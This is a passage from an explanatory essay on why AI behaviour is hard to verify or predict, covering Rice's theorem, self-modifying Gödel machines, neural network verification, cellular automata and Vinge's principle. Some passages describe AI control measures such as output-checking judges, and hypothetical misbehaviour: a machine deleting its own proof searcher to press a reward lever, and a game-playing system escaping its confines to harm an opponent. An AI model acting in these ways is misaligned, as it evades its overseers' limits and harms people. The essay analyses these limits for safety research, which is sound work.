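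The designer can also choose what to build. In a programming language where the number of repetitions must be fixed before each loop starts, every program halts. Melo and colleagues similarly conclude from their own result that designers can start with a few components and operations that provably have the desired property and combine them into an unlimited number of systems that provably have it too. They therefore want alignment to be built into the architecture rather than checked by inspecting an arbitrary finished model.

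Computability theory also allows a checker that sometimes outputs "don't know". If it approves only programs it can prove are good, it will never approve a bad one, but it will reject some good ones. Many compilers, the programs that translate code into a form the computer can run, already work this way when they reject code that might mix up numbers and text.

Rice's theorem also applies to programs that never learn, such as Adder with Mystery in front of it or a payroll program. People understand many payroll programs, so the theorem cannot be what makes learned programs harder to understand.

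The theorem also concerns only what a program does, not how it works, so it bears on opacity of behaviour but not on opacity of mechanism. Two programs can multiply numbers in completely different ways, but if they always give the same answers, Rice's theorem treats them alike. Some questions about mechanism are undecidable too, such as whether a program will ever reach a certain line of its code, but the same replies apply. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) disputes part of the argument by Alfonseca and colleagues and finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral or contained.

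### Systems that rewrite themselves

A learner's program changes as it learns, so a proof about today's version may not apply to tomorrow's. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) bases an impossibility argument on this. It describes self-modification as a rule that takes any program and produces its successor, and it treats safety as a property of a program's answers. It then proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its successor has the same status, safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of having a successor with the same status.

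The theorem applies only if the successor's behaviour depends solely on the old program's behaviour. A program that never answers must count as unsafe, and its successor must be unsafe too. The rule of change must also turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, so the theorem covers only rules already known to be dangerous in some cases.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, but this does not follow. In a simple counterexample, a program is safe if it answers every input with an even number, and the rule of change depends on the program's answer to the input 0. If that answer is 0, the successor answers 1 to every input, which is unsafe. Otherwise, the successor adds 2 to each of the old program's answers. This rule meets all the theorem's conditions. If the first program answers 2 to every input,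 its successors answer 4, then 6, then 8, and so on, so every version is plainly safe even though the behaviour never stops changing.

The example also contradicts his claim that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after its next change. Here, an algorithm only has to run the program on 0 and check whether the answer is 0. The theorem's proof depends on programs that may never answer, and those are not safe to begin with.

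Other rules of change defeat every checker, even for safe programs. Suppose the successor first searches all the old program's answers for a zero, and answers 2 to everything once it finds one. To know whether the successor will ever answer, someone would have to know whether a search that may never end will succeed. Whether lasting certification is possible therefore depends on the rule of change. In a learning system, that rule is the learning procedure, which the designer chooses.

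Gumbau Mezquita also proves that for any finite set of tests, some program behaves well on the tested inputs and badly on all others, however the tests grow from one version to the next. The result assumes that the tester sees only the program's behaviour. Someone who read the program in his proof would find the part that distinguishes test inputs from the rest, though in a trained network this could be much harder to spot. He states that none of his results show that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

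### Finite systems and the cost of checking

Real computers have limited memory, and much of modern AI always halts. A single pass through a neural network takes a fixed number of simple steps. If the input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and Melo and colleagues point out that someone could in principle run the network on every one and show each output to the judge, which makes the question decidable.

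Checking every possible input may still be hopeless in practice. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and receives prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1,000 possible prompts, or about 10^4,699. A computer that had checked a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36.

Loops can bring back undecidability as well. To write a reply, the software around a language model runs the network repeatedly until it produces a marker that ends the text. The network may never produce that marker, so developers set a maximum length. An agent adds an outer loop, in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting that loop too, for example with a counter that eventually forces the system into a final state. They would like only about 32 such states, few enough for a group of specialists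 to examine each one.

They also suggest a less demanding safeguard than checking every input. The system runs the judge on each output as it appears and substitutes a harmless standard reply whenever the judge rejects it. If the network and the judge always halt, every output is certain to pass. They acknowledge that writing the judge is the hard part. The filter would also leave the network's mechanism as opaque as before.

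A method that exploits a network's structure might be faster than checking inputs one at a time, but it would also face limits. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues studied networks built from a common type of unit that outputs its total if the total is positive and zero otherwise. They proved that it is *NP-complete* to decide whether such a network has an input that meets one set of simple conditions and produces an output that meets another. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case. A method that did so for one of these problems could be used to solve all of them quickly.

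The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Imagine a puzzle with a long list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". Let the inputs a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false. A single unit can compute

max(0, c − a − b),

which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Give each condition its own unit and add up the results. The network can then output 0 only if the puzzle has a solution. (A few extra units stop the inputs from cheating with values such as one half.) So anyone who could quickly settle questions about all networks of this kind could quickly solve all such puzzles.

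This hardness result, like Rice's theorem, is about the worst cases, and a trained network need not resemble a difficult logic puzzle. The same paper proved useful facts about networks of 300 units each that were designed to warn drones of collisions, including that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Newer tools handle much larger networks. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025, calculates upper and lower limits for each unit's output and splits the problem into smaller cases when the limits are too loose. It can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but it usually proves only modest facts about them, such as that no slight change to the pixels of one particular picture will alter the label.

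Gumbau Mezquita argues that for self-modifying systems the worst cases are harder still, even on a fixed, finite machine. He compares them with chess, which has a finite number of positions (about 10^44) and a best move in each, though no computer could work through them all. He notes that this does not make every safety condition hard to check. He also shows that no algorithm can verify a condition for all possible finite machines, but a designer with one machine doesn't need such an algorithm.

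### A search that accepts only proven programs

Instead of taking a finished program and looking for a proof, a designer can build a system that refuses any new program until it has a proof. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a procedure that does this. The user supplies a precise statement of a problem, which may be a program that solves it correctly but slowly. The procedure then divides the computer's time among three processes:

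- The proof searcher gets 10 per cent. It goes through all possible proofs in a formal system, starting with the shortest. Whenever one proves that some program always gives the same answer as the original, within a stated time limit, it adds the program and its limit to a list.
- The timekeeper also gets 10 per cent. It works out how many steps each limit allows for the input in question, and it keeps track of the program with the lowest.
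- The runner gets 80 per cent. It runs the best program found so far for 1 step, then starts again with whichever is now best for 2 steps, then 4, then 8, until a program finishes.

Let p be any program that provably solves the problem, and t(x) a provable limit on its running time for the input x. Hutter proves that the whole procedure takes at most

5·t(x) + d·s(x) + c

steps, where s(x) is the time needed to calculate t(x), and c and d are constants that depend on p but not on x. The 5 comes from the runner's doubling. The first run long enough for p to finish lasts at most 2t(x) steps, and all the runs up to that point add up to less than twice as many, or 4t(x). Since the runner has only 80 per cent of the computer's time, this takes 4t(x)/0.8, which is 5t(x).

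So for large enough inputs, the procedure takes at most about five times as long as the fastest provable method, provided that the method's time limit is quick to calculate. This holds even if nobody has discovered that method yet. Hutter's example was multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ steps, and mathematicians knew of one that takes a multiple of n^2.81. Hutter did not know whether any method could finish in a multiple of n² log n steps. If one provably could, his procedure would take at most about five times as long as that method for large enough tables.

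The drawback is that the constant c doubles with every extra bit in the length of the proof. Hutter calls such constants "tremendous". For a proof of only 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text, c is more than 10^300 steps.

The procedure still acquires programs that its designer neither wrote nor foresaw. The designer knows that every one of them solves the stated problem, but might not know how. A short program can be very hard to follow, and a computer can check a proof that no person could read. In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016), Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that every way of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue gives the same colour to some three numbers with a² + b² = c². The proof took up about 200 terabytes.

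### The Gödel machine

Hutter's procedure finds new programs, but its own proof searcher never changes. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a system that can rewrite all of its software, including its proof searcher. The system is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

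The designer gives the machine an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code and what people know about its surroundings. They also include a *utility function*, a formula for how well the machine is doing, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. While the problem solver runs, the proof searcher tries out small programs that write proofs and can propose new code for any part of the machine. The machine makes a proposed change only if it finds a proof that switching now will bring more expected utility than continuing as it is.

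If the machine carries on as it is, it keeps searching for something better. So if waiting for a better change had higher expected utility, the machine could not prove that it should switch now, as long as its axioms were consistent. Schmidhuber therefore calls every change it makes "globally optimal". The same test protects the machine's goals, because it can adopt a new utility function only if doing so is provably better according to the old one. The machine might even prove that it should stop learning. If repeatedly pressing one lever brought the most reward, it could delete its proof searcher to press the lever faster.

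All this is relative to the axioms. If they describe the surroundings wrongly, a perfectly valid proof can recommend a disastrous change.

Schmidhuber considers whether Rice's theorem is a problem for the machine and answers "Not at all", because the machine ignores any change whose value it cannot prove. He adds that the theorem applies to programs with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine will encounter only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

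The cost of finding proofs is a bigger problem. The initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of its time that shrinks with the program's length. If there are 16 possible instructions, a program of 100 instructions gets about one part in 10^120. Schmidhuber criticises Hutter's method for delays of this kind, which he puts at far more than a factor of 10^1,000, and argues that the Gödel machine could reduce its own by improving the searcher. But it would first have to find a proof that the improvement helps, using the slow searcher. His paper ends by asking which theorems a designer should add at the start to make the machine practical. (The later Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proofs with tests.)

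### Trusting a successor

A machine that rewrites its proof searcher must rely on proofs it has not yet seen. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 limits this reliance. For any statement S, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable here, then S is true", then it can already prove S. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can trust its own proofs of a statement only when it can already prove that statement.

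By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove "if this system can prove that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2" could also prove that 1 = 2. So a consistent system cannot prove even this seemingly weak claim about its own reliability.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then S is true." Suppose the system can prove L. It can then also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof, and from these two facts it can prove S. The system can reproduce this reasoning, so it can prove "if L is provable, then S is provable". Now assume the system can also prove its own reliability about S, that is, "if S is provable, then S is true". Together these give "if L is provable, then S is true", which is L itself. The system can therefore prove L, and so, as shown above, it can prove S.

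Suppose a machine acts only when it has proved that an action will achieve its goal, and it is designing a better successor that works the same way. It can't list the successor's future actions, because a better machine is meant to find actions the first one has not found. It could instead try to prove that the successor will act only on proofs, and that whatever the successor proves is true. If both machines use the same axioms, the last step requires the kind of self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out. Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*. The machine could safely trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

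The obstacle limits which changes the machine can prove useful. This is consistent with Schmidhuber's theorem, which guarantees only that any change the machine proves useful is a good one. The machine might still approve a change that only produced the same proofs faster, because any fault in the proofs would affect the old version too. It is much harder to see how it could approve a successor that reasons in new ways. Considering only proofs up to a certain length, as a real computer must, wouldn't help, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for such proofs.

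Researchers have suggested several ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes that the successor only look for proofs and leave all action to the original machine, which can deal with one result at a time. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean barring changes to some of its code. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies the assumptions that Löb's proof needs, so that logicians can design systems without one of them. One candidate for removal is the common axiom that a reasoner knows that whatever it knows is true. In a system where Löb's theorem holds, a reasoner with this axiom would "know" everything, including falsehoods.

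A different approach is to give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They prove that an agent which chooses its responses to all situations at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as only its outward behaviour affects how well it does. This is because any plan that involves self-modification has an alternative that produces the same behaviour without it. They do not find this very satisfying, since an agent that decides everything beforehand has no later self to trust. They have a similar result for an agent that decides one situation at a time, but it relies on the assumption, which they call "bold and unjustifiable", that the agent's separate decisions already fit together well. For now, this work shows a possible route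 more than a solution.

### Do such designs give up generality?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a system allowed to act only when it has a proof must pass up safe and legitimate actions whose proofs are too long. In his view, stopping for a new check after every change makes a system slower, and allowing it to change itself only in approved ways reduces its capacity to improve. He concludes that every way of escaping his theorems sacrifices generality, speed or certainty.

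He is right that something is lost, because a Gödel machine makes only the changes it can prove are improvements and so misses some real ones. But this does not make such systems "narrow", his word for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. Hutter's procedure accepts any precisely stated problem, and a Gödel machine can keep rewriting any line of its code for as long as it finds proofs.

The more serious limitation is that most of what people want machines to learn has no precise specification. Hutter admits that for poorly specified problems his theorem "does not help at all". Pomerleau's van learned from a person's driving because nobody could write down, in terms of pixels, what a road is. Nobody could have proved the network's reliance on grass safe or unsafe without axioms about what roadsides look like. Rice's theorem was not the obstacle, since good driving would have been just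 as hard to specify for a system with only a thousand possible inputs.

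## Knowing the rules without foreseeing the result

Rice's theorem is compatible with a designer knowing every rule of a particular program. The designer may still be unable to predict what the program will do, either because working out the result takes too many steps or because the program is better at its task than the designer is. The Game of Life is an especially clear example of the first problem because its rules are so short.

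The British mathematician John Conway invented the game in 1970. It has no players. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each live or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, gives the rules, which apply to every cell at the same moment:

- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.
- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, and any other live cell dies.

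The *glider*, a pattern of five live cells, reappears in the same shape every four generations (rounds of the rules), one cell further along a diagonal. Anyone who has checked four generations by hand can predict that after 400 the glider will be 100 cells further along that diagonal, if it hits nothing on the way.

The *R-pentomino* also starts with five live cells, but it grows into a large, irregular pattern, and nobody has found a rule like the glider's for it. When the columnist Martin Gardner introduced the game to the public in October 1970, Conway had followed this pattern for 460 generations without seeing it settle. People discovered by running it on a computer that it settles after 1,103 generations, leaving shapes that stay still, shapes that blink, and six gliders moving away from the rest.

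Conway wrote the rules himself, and nothing in them depends on chance. He could have explained why any cell was live in generation 460 by pointing to that cell and its eight neighbours in generation 459. The behaviour was still opaque to him, although he understood the mechanism completely.

### Is there really no shortcut?

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no method finds its outcome much faster than running it. He suspects that such processes are common in nature and even among very simple programs. Many of his examples are *elementary cellular automata*. Each is a row of black and white cells with a rule that sets a cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and the rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

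A complicated pattern can still have a shortcut for predicting it. Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. A single black cell grows into an intricate pattern of nested triangles, and the black cells match the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, where each number is the sum of the two above it. Entry k of row n (counting from zero) is odd if, when both numbers are written in binary, k has no 1 where n has a 0. For an entry in row one million, someone can check this by comparing 20 pairs of digits instead of filling in about a trillion cells.

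A system can behave without any visible pattern for a long time and then become predictable. Langton's ant walks on a grid of squares that all start white. It turns left on a white square and right on a black one, then switches the square's colour and steps forward. It wanders with no visible pattern for about 10,000 steps, then does something nobody could have guessed from the rules: it starts repeating a cycle of 104 steps that carries it off in a straight line. From then on, its path is easy to forecast.

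Under Rule 30, if a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes its left neighbour's colour at the next step. Otherwise, it takes the opposite of that colour. When the pattern starts from a single black cell, the column below that cell looks like a record of coin tosses, and no one has yet found a way to predict it much faster than running the rule. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered prizes for answering three questions about this column. One is whether it ever begins to repeat, which it had not done in its first billion steps. Another is whether finding the nth cell takes at least about n steps of work. Running the rule takes about n² steps, so a much faster method could exist even if the answer is yes. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) still treats the question as open.

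Even defining irreducibility is difficult, because a supposed shortcut might pass through much the same steps in a slightly different form. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, addressed this by defining a function f as irreducible if every program that computes f(n) must produce, along the way, results that quickly yield f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n − 1). They proved that no program can compute f(n) for such a function faster than the best program that lists all the values up to f(n) in order. The theorem applies only to irreducible functions, and Zwirn wrote in 2023 that mathematicians had yet to prove that any function meets the definition.

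The definition also requires that a fastest program exist for comparison. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) points to Blum's speed-up theorem, which states that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves one of these problems, another solves it significantly faster.

Irreducibility is easier to prove if only small programs count as shortcuts. In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, Wolfram ran all 4,096 Turing machines (simplified models of a computer) with two internal states and two symbols. Of these, 2,017 always halt, and between them they compute 189 different functions. For eight of the functions, even the fastest of these machines needs about 2n² steps on an input of n digits. This proves there is no shortcut among machines of that size, but larger machines may do better. Some machines with a third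 state are slightly faster on one of the eight functions, taking 1 + 2n + 2n² steps instead of 1 + 4n + 2n².

Given a suitable starting row, rule 110 can imitate any computer. The halting problem therefore applies to it, and no algorithm can work out the eventual outcome of every starting row. When some writers describe rule 110 as proven to be irreducible, they mean this weaker result. It leaves open whether someone could find row one million without working through most of the rows before it, and Zwirn lists rule 110 among the cases where irreducibility is unproved.

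Even if Wolfram is right and many learned programs are irreducible, their designers could still find out what these programs do by running them, as people did with the R-pentomino, which takes time but no insight. Having to run the program is a serious obstacle when a designer needs the answer before the run can finish, or doesn't yet have the inputs. Pomerleau, for example, could run his steering network on any picture he had, but he had no picture of the bridge until the van got there.

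Zwirn would object that knowing the rules is not the same as understanding the result. He argues that understanding a process partly means being able to run it in one's head, and that when there are too many steps to do so, "the sensation of understanding fades away". On this view, Conway did not fully understand the R-pentomino. That is a fair use of "understand", but Conway knew the whole mechanism and lacked only a summary short enough to hold in mind. Zwirn treats the difference as one of degree, since a being that could run thousands of steps in its head would find the same pattern unsurprising.

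### Forecasts that leave out the detail

Irreducibility blocks shortcuts to the full result, and people often want to know much less than that. In 2004 two physicists, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for *coarse-grained* descriptions of cellular automata, which drop the detail and track only large-scale features. They proceeded as follows:

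1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a way to sum up each block as one coarse cell, for example by making the coarse cell black only if the whole block is black.
3. Look for a rule for the coarse cells that always gives the right answer. Running the original rule for N steps and then summing up must give the same row as summing up first and then running the coarse rule for one step.
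4. If no such rule exists, try another summary or another block size.

The two routes have to agree exactly for every starting row. This is possible with rule 146, under which a cell turns black if all three cells are black, or if exactly one is black and it is not the middle one. The resulting picture looks random, but with blocks of three cells and the all-black summary, the coarse cells obey rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier.

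The reason is that three black cells in a row can only come from five black cells in a row one step earlier. Anyone can check this by fitting together the rule's three patterns that produce a black cell. So a solid black stretch loses one cell at each end at every step, whatever surrounds it. A stretch of 99 cells will shrink to three after 48 steps. This forecast is quick to make, but it leaves out all the small shapes that appear and disappear around the stretch.

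Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and the versions that swap black and white. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched for coarse rules that were also elementary, using blocks of up to seven cells. Their search ran on a laptop, whereas the original brute-force search would have taken about 10²⁷ years for blocks of that size. They found no coarse rules for the same 16, and nobody knows whether those 16 have coarse-grained descriptions.

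The figure of 240 overstates the result. Many of those rules were simple to begin with, and nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. The only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld counted as proven irreducible was rule 110, in the weaker sense, and its predictable description contains almost no information. The pattern white-black-white-black-white can occur in the starting row but never afterwards, so a forecast that it will be absent from later rows is always correct.

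Two years later, Israeli and Goldenfeld gave a better example in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. They took a 14-colour automaton that can imitate every other automaton and filled the gaps in its rule table so that cells there kept their colour. The resulting automaton has a coarse version with four colours that never change. This version correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the more complicated activity around them. Israeli and Goldenfeld also suggest that nearly all automata have a coarse-grained description at a large enough scale, but they support this with numerical experiments rather than a proof.

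*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) draws the bolder conclusion that irreducibility "reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables". In its example, the molecules of air in a room move chaotically, yet the air's pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law, pV = nRT. This shows that a chaotic system can have a simple large-scale description, but it doesn't show that every system has one, and nobody has yet found one for rule 30.

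A coarse-grained description may also omit what somebody wants to know. Rule 184 is a crude model of single-lane traffic in which each black cell is a car that moves one cell to the right whenever the space ahead is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse version tracks stretches of empty road, flowing traffic and jams. That would suit a road planner, but not a driver who wants to know when a particular car will arrive. Similarly, the scaling curves that forecast GPT-4's loss describe training at a coarse level and don't predict which skills the network will pick up.

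### A chess player whose makers could not guess its moves

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match. Its builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, described it in *Deep Blue* (2002). The computer tried each legal move, each possible reply, and so on, many moves ahead. It scored the positions it reached using about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. It then worked backwards from the scores to choose a move, assuming that each side would always play its best move.

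Deep Blue's builders wrote its search and chose and tuned most of its features by hand. It owed very little to learning, so learning cannot be the reason they were unable to foresee its moves. The article *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety, gives a different reason. If the programmers could have predicted every move, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted, but they were much weaker players.

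*Vinge's principle* is that one cannot predict exactly what a more capable agent will do, because anyone who could would be just as capable. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a greater-than-human intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* sets two conditions on the principle. First, it applies only where perfect play is out of reach. In noughts and crosses, anyone who knows the basic strategy already plays perfectly, so no machine can play better. Second, it covers only predictions people make without a machine's help. One reader asked whether a person could carry out Deep Blue's calculations on paper. This is possible in principle, but Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second, so a person examining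 one a second would need nearly 600 years for a move that took Deep Blue three minutes.

Deep Blue's superior skill came largely from a huge amount of calculation, but skill does not always require that. A grandmaster may see the right move at a glance, and a beginner still couldn't have guessed it.

### Equal odds on every move, opposite odds on the game

It is possible to know a good deal about a player without knowing what it will do next. Arbital shows this with a thought experiment. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and that its opponent, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5 per cent. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its move at random using those same probabilities. The opponent's predictions for the next move are the same for both machines, but the opponent expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

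A simplified case shows why. Suppose that exactly one of the 20 moves avoids a quick defeat, that the opponent cannot tell which, and that Deep Blue always finds it. For either machine, the chance of surviving the turn is the sum, over all 20 moves m, of

P(the machine plays m) × P(it survives, given that it plays m).

The first factor is 0.05 for every move and for both machines. RandomBlue's choice is no evidence about which move is the saving one, so its second factor is also 0.05, and its chance of survival is 20 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.05. Deep Blue plays a move only if it is the saving one, so its second factor is 1, and its chance of survival is 20 × 0.05 × 1 = 1. Deep Blue is certain to survive ten such positions in a row, while RandomBlue's chance is about one in ten trillion.

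The opponent's forecast of the result therefore depends on knowing that Deep Blue selects moves for their quality, a fact the list of probabilities leaves out. For the same reason, an odd-looking move by Deep Blue probably means that it has found something the opponent overlooked, while the same move by RandomBlue is probably just a bad move.

Kasparov seems to have confused the two in 1997. Near the end of the first game, Deep Blue made a rook move that served no obvious purpose. According to Nate Silver in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Kasparov took it as a sign that the machine had looked extraordinarily far ahead. Campbell told Silver it was a bug. The program had failed to settle on a move, so it chose one at random. The builders had not foreseen this, but they found the cause and fixed it by the next day.

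*Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an everyday example of an outcome that is easier to predict than the actions leading to it. A friend is driving a visitor to the airport in a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn but is confident that they will arrive. One reader found this unremarkable. A thermostat set to 20°C keeps a room at 20°C, though nobody can say when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The result is predictable because the thermostat corrects any departure from 20°C.

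Both examples depend on knowing what the system aims at and that it is competent. Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim because they had written the goal of winning into the program. The designers of a learning system have less evidence of what it aims at. Pomerleau trained his network to keep to the road and had good reason to think that it would, but on part of the route it was keeping away from the grass instead. His forecast held only as long as keeping away from the grass also kept it on the road.

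### A proof that superintelligence is unpredictable

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned Vinge's principle into a theorem about *superintelligence*, meaning a system that is smarter than any person. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions such a system will take to achieve its goals, even if the goals are known. His proof is short:

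1. Suppose that the claim is false, so that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. This makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict the decisions.

The supposition in the first line is that someone can predict the decisions consistently. Even if every step is sound, refuting it shows only that everyone will sometimes be wrong. A person might still be right 99 times out of 100. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance, but says his result limits how good they can be.

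The second line holds only if the prediction arrives in time and the person has the means to act on it. Neither is guaranteed, but the proof has a bigger problem in its third line. Predicting a system's decisions by running a copy of it takes no skill at the task. Suppose a child has an exact copy of Deep Blue, enters each position and reads off the move before the original plays it. The child can now make all of Deep Blue's decisions but is no better at chess than before.

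Yampolskiy could reply that the child and the copy *together* are as good as Deep Blue. That is true, but the problem is then in the fourth line, because a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, but not necessarily smarter than a person who has a copy of it. If "person" means someone without tools, the proof may well work, but it wouldn't apply to designers, who have computers. If it means someone with any tools they like, a person with a copy can match the superintelligence and there is no contradiction.

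Running a copy of a system to predict its behavior has practical limits. The copy must receive the same inputs as the original, including any random numbers. This is easy in chess, where the whole position is on the board, but much harder for an agent that will be answering next month's email. Running a copy of a dangerous system may also be dangerous. Someone who uses a copy to learn a chess program's next move may still not know the move's purpose or who will win.

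Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", although he thinks people can still make AI safer. This conclusion follows only if people must know what a system will do before they can know that it is harmless. Nobody needed to predict Deep Blue's moves to be sure that it would not injure anyone, because it could only choose chess moves.

Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that every computer that plays a game is also a physical object in a much more complicated world. A sufficiently capable player might use its own circuits as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. So a limit on a system's actions is only as reliable as the designer's knowledge of everything the system could do. Such limits still have some value, but this is a good reason not to trust them blindly when the system is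 very capable, whether or not anyone can predict which action it will choose.

Yampolskiy also quotes people who expect much to remain predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that competing superintelligences would follow familiar economic reasoning, and that the values people give a system would largely determine how it shapes the world. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, points out that the laws of physics rule out some futures. These forecasts are all coarse-grained, and Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's work as a practical demonstration that such forecasts are possible.

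His proof does not cover explanations made after the event, and he distinguishes unpredictability from unexplainability. After a game, Deep Blue's builders could find the line of play behind a move in the record of its search. A strong player might then see in a few minutes why the move was good, even though they had no chance of finding it during the game. This is common because checking a solution is often much easier than discovering it.

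### Good moves that nobody would recognise

Explaining a move afterwards works only if people can follow the reasons. Yudkowsky calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* if we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds. This depends on the setting. A novice can't hold all of a strong chess program's possible strategies within the game in mind, but knows that it won't knock the board over. An uncontainable agent doesn't have to be more capable than people, since it may search among options that people find hard to think about. Pomerleau's network surprised him even though it drove much worse than he did.

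In the *strong* form, the agent knows facts that we don't, and uses them to form strategies we would not recognise as good even if we saw them in advance. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. This person would understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river, but would not recognise the sketch as a solution because they don't know the physics behind it.

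The example assumes that nobody switches the air conditioner on or explains it. If somebody switched it on, the owner of the house would soon agree that it worked. A teacher could also explain that a gas heats up when compressed and cools down when it expands. So some physics lessons could remove the opacity in this example.

Unpredictability is a bigger problem when people have to approve a plan before anyone carries it out. To someone who lacks the relevant facts, a brilliant plan, a mistaken one and a harmful one may all look equally strange. A trial run can show whether an air conditioner works, and it does no harm if the machine fails. Trials are less useful for a plan that works only once or cannot be undone. This is the strongest argument against the view that later explanations make unpredictability harmless.

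Sometimes there may be no short explanation. Programmers have built tables that contain the perfect move for every chess position with up to seven pieces. They started from all possible checkmates and worked backwards, marking the positions that are one move from mate, then two, and so on. Some of the forced wins in these tables last more than 500 moves, and even grandmasters can make little sense of long stretches of them. If someone asks why a knight should retreat to the corner, the only answer may be that this move leads to mate in 412 moves and any other would take longer.

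These tables are transparent in mechanism, because the method is simple and fully known, and in behaviour, because anyone can look up the next move. They are opaque in justification, because people can verify that each move is right but can't give the kind of reason that would help a player in a similar position. Sometimes such reasons exist and can be found later, as when grandmasters learned some chess ideas that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero.

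A much bigger example came from mathematics in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and several independent checks confirmed it. But Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asked whether anyone would ever understand the proof.

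Mathematicians can accept that the theorem is true and that each line follows from earlier ones, but they don't know why this particular route leads to the theorem, which they would need to know to use the same idea elsewhere. The proof may be hard to understand partly because of how it was written, since the first version of a proof is often longer than necessary, but a shorter proof would not necessarily be clearer.

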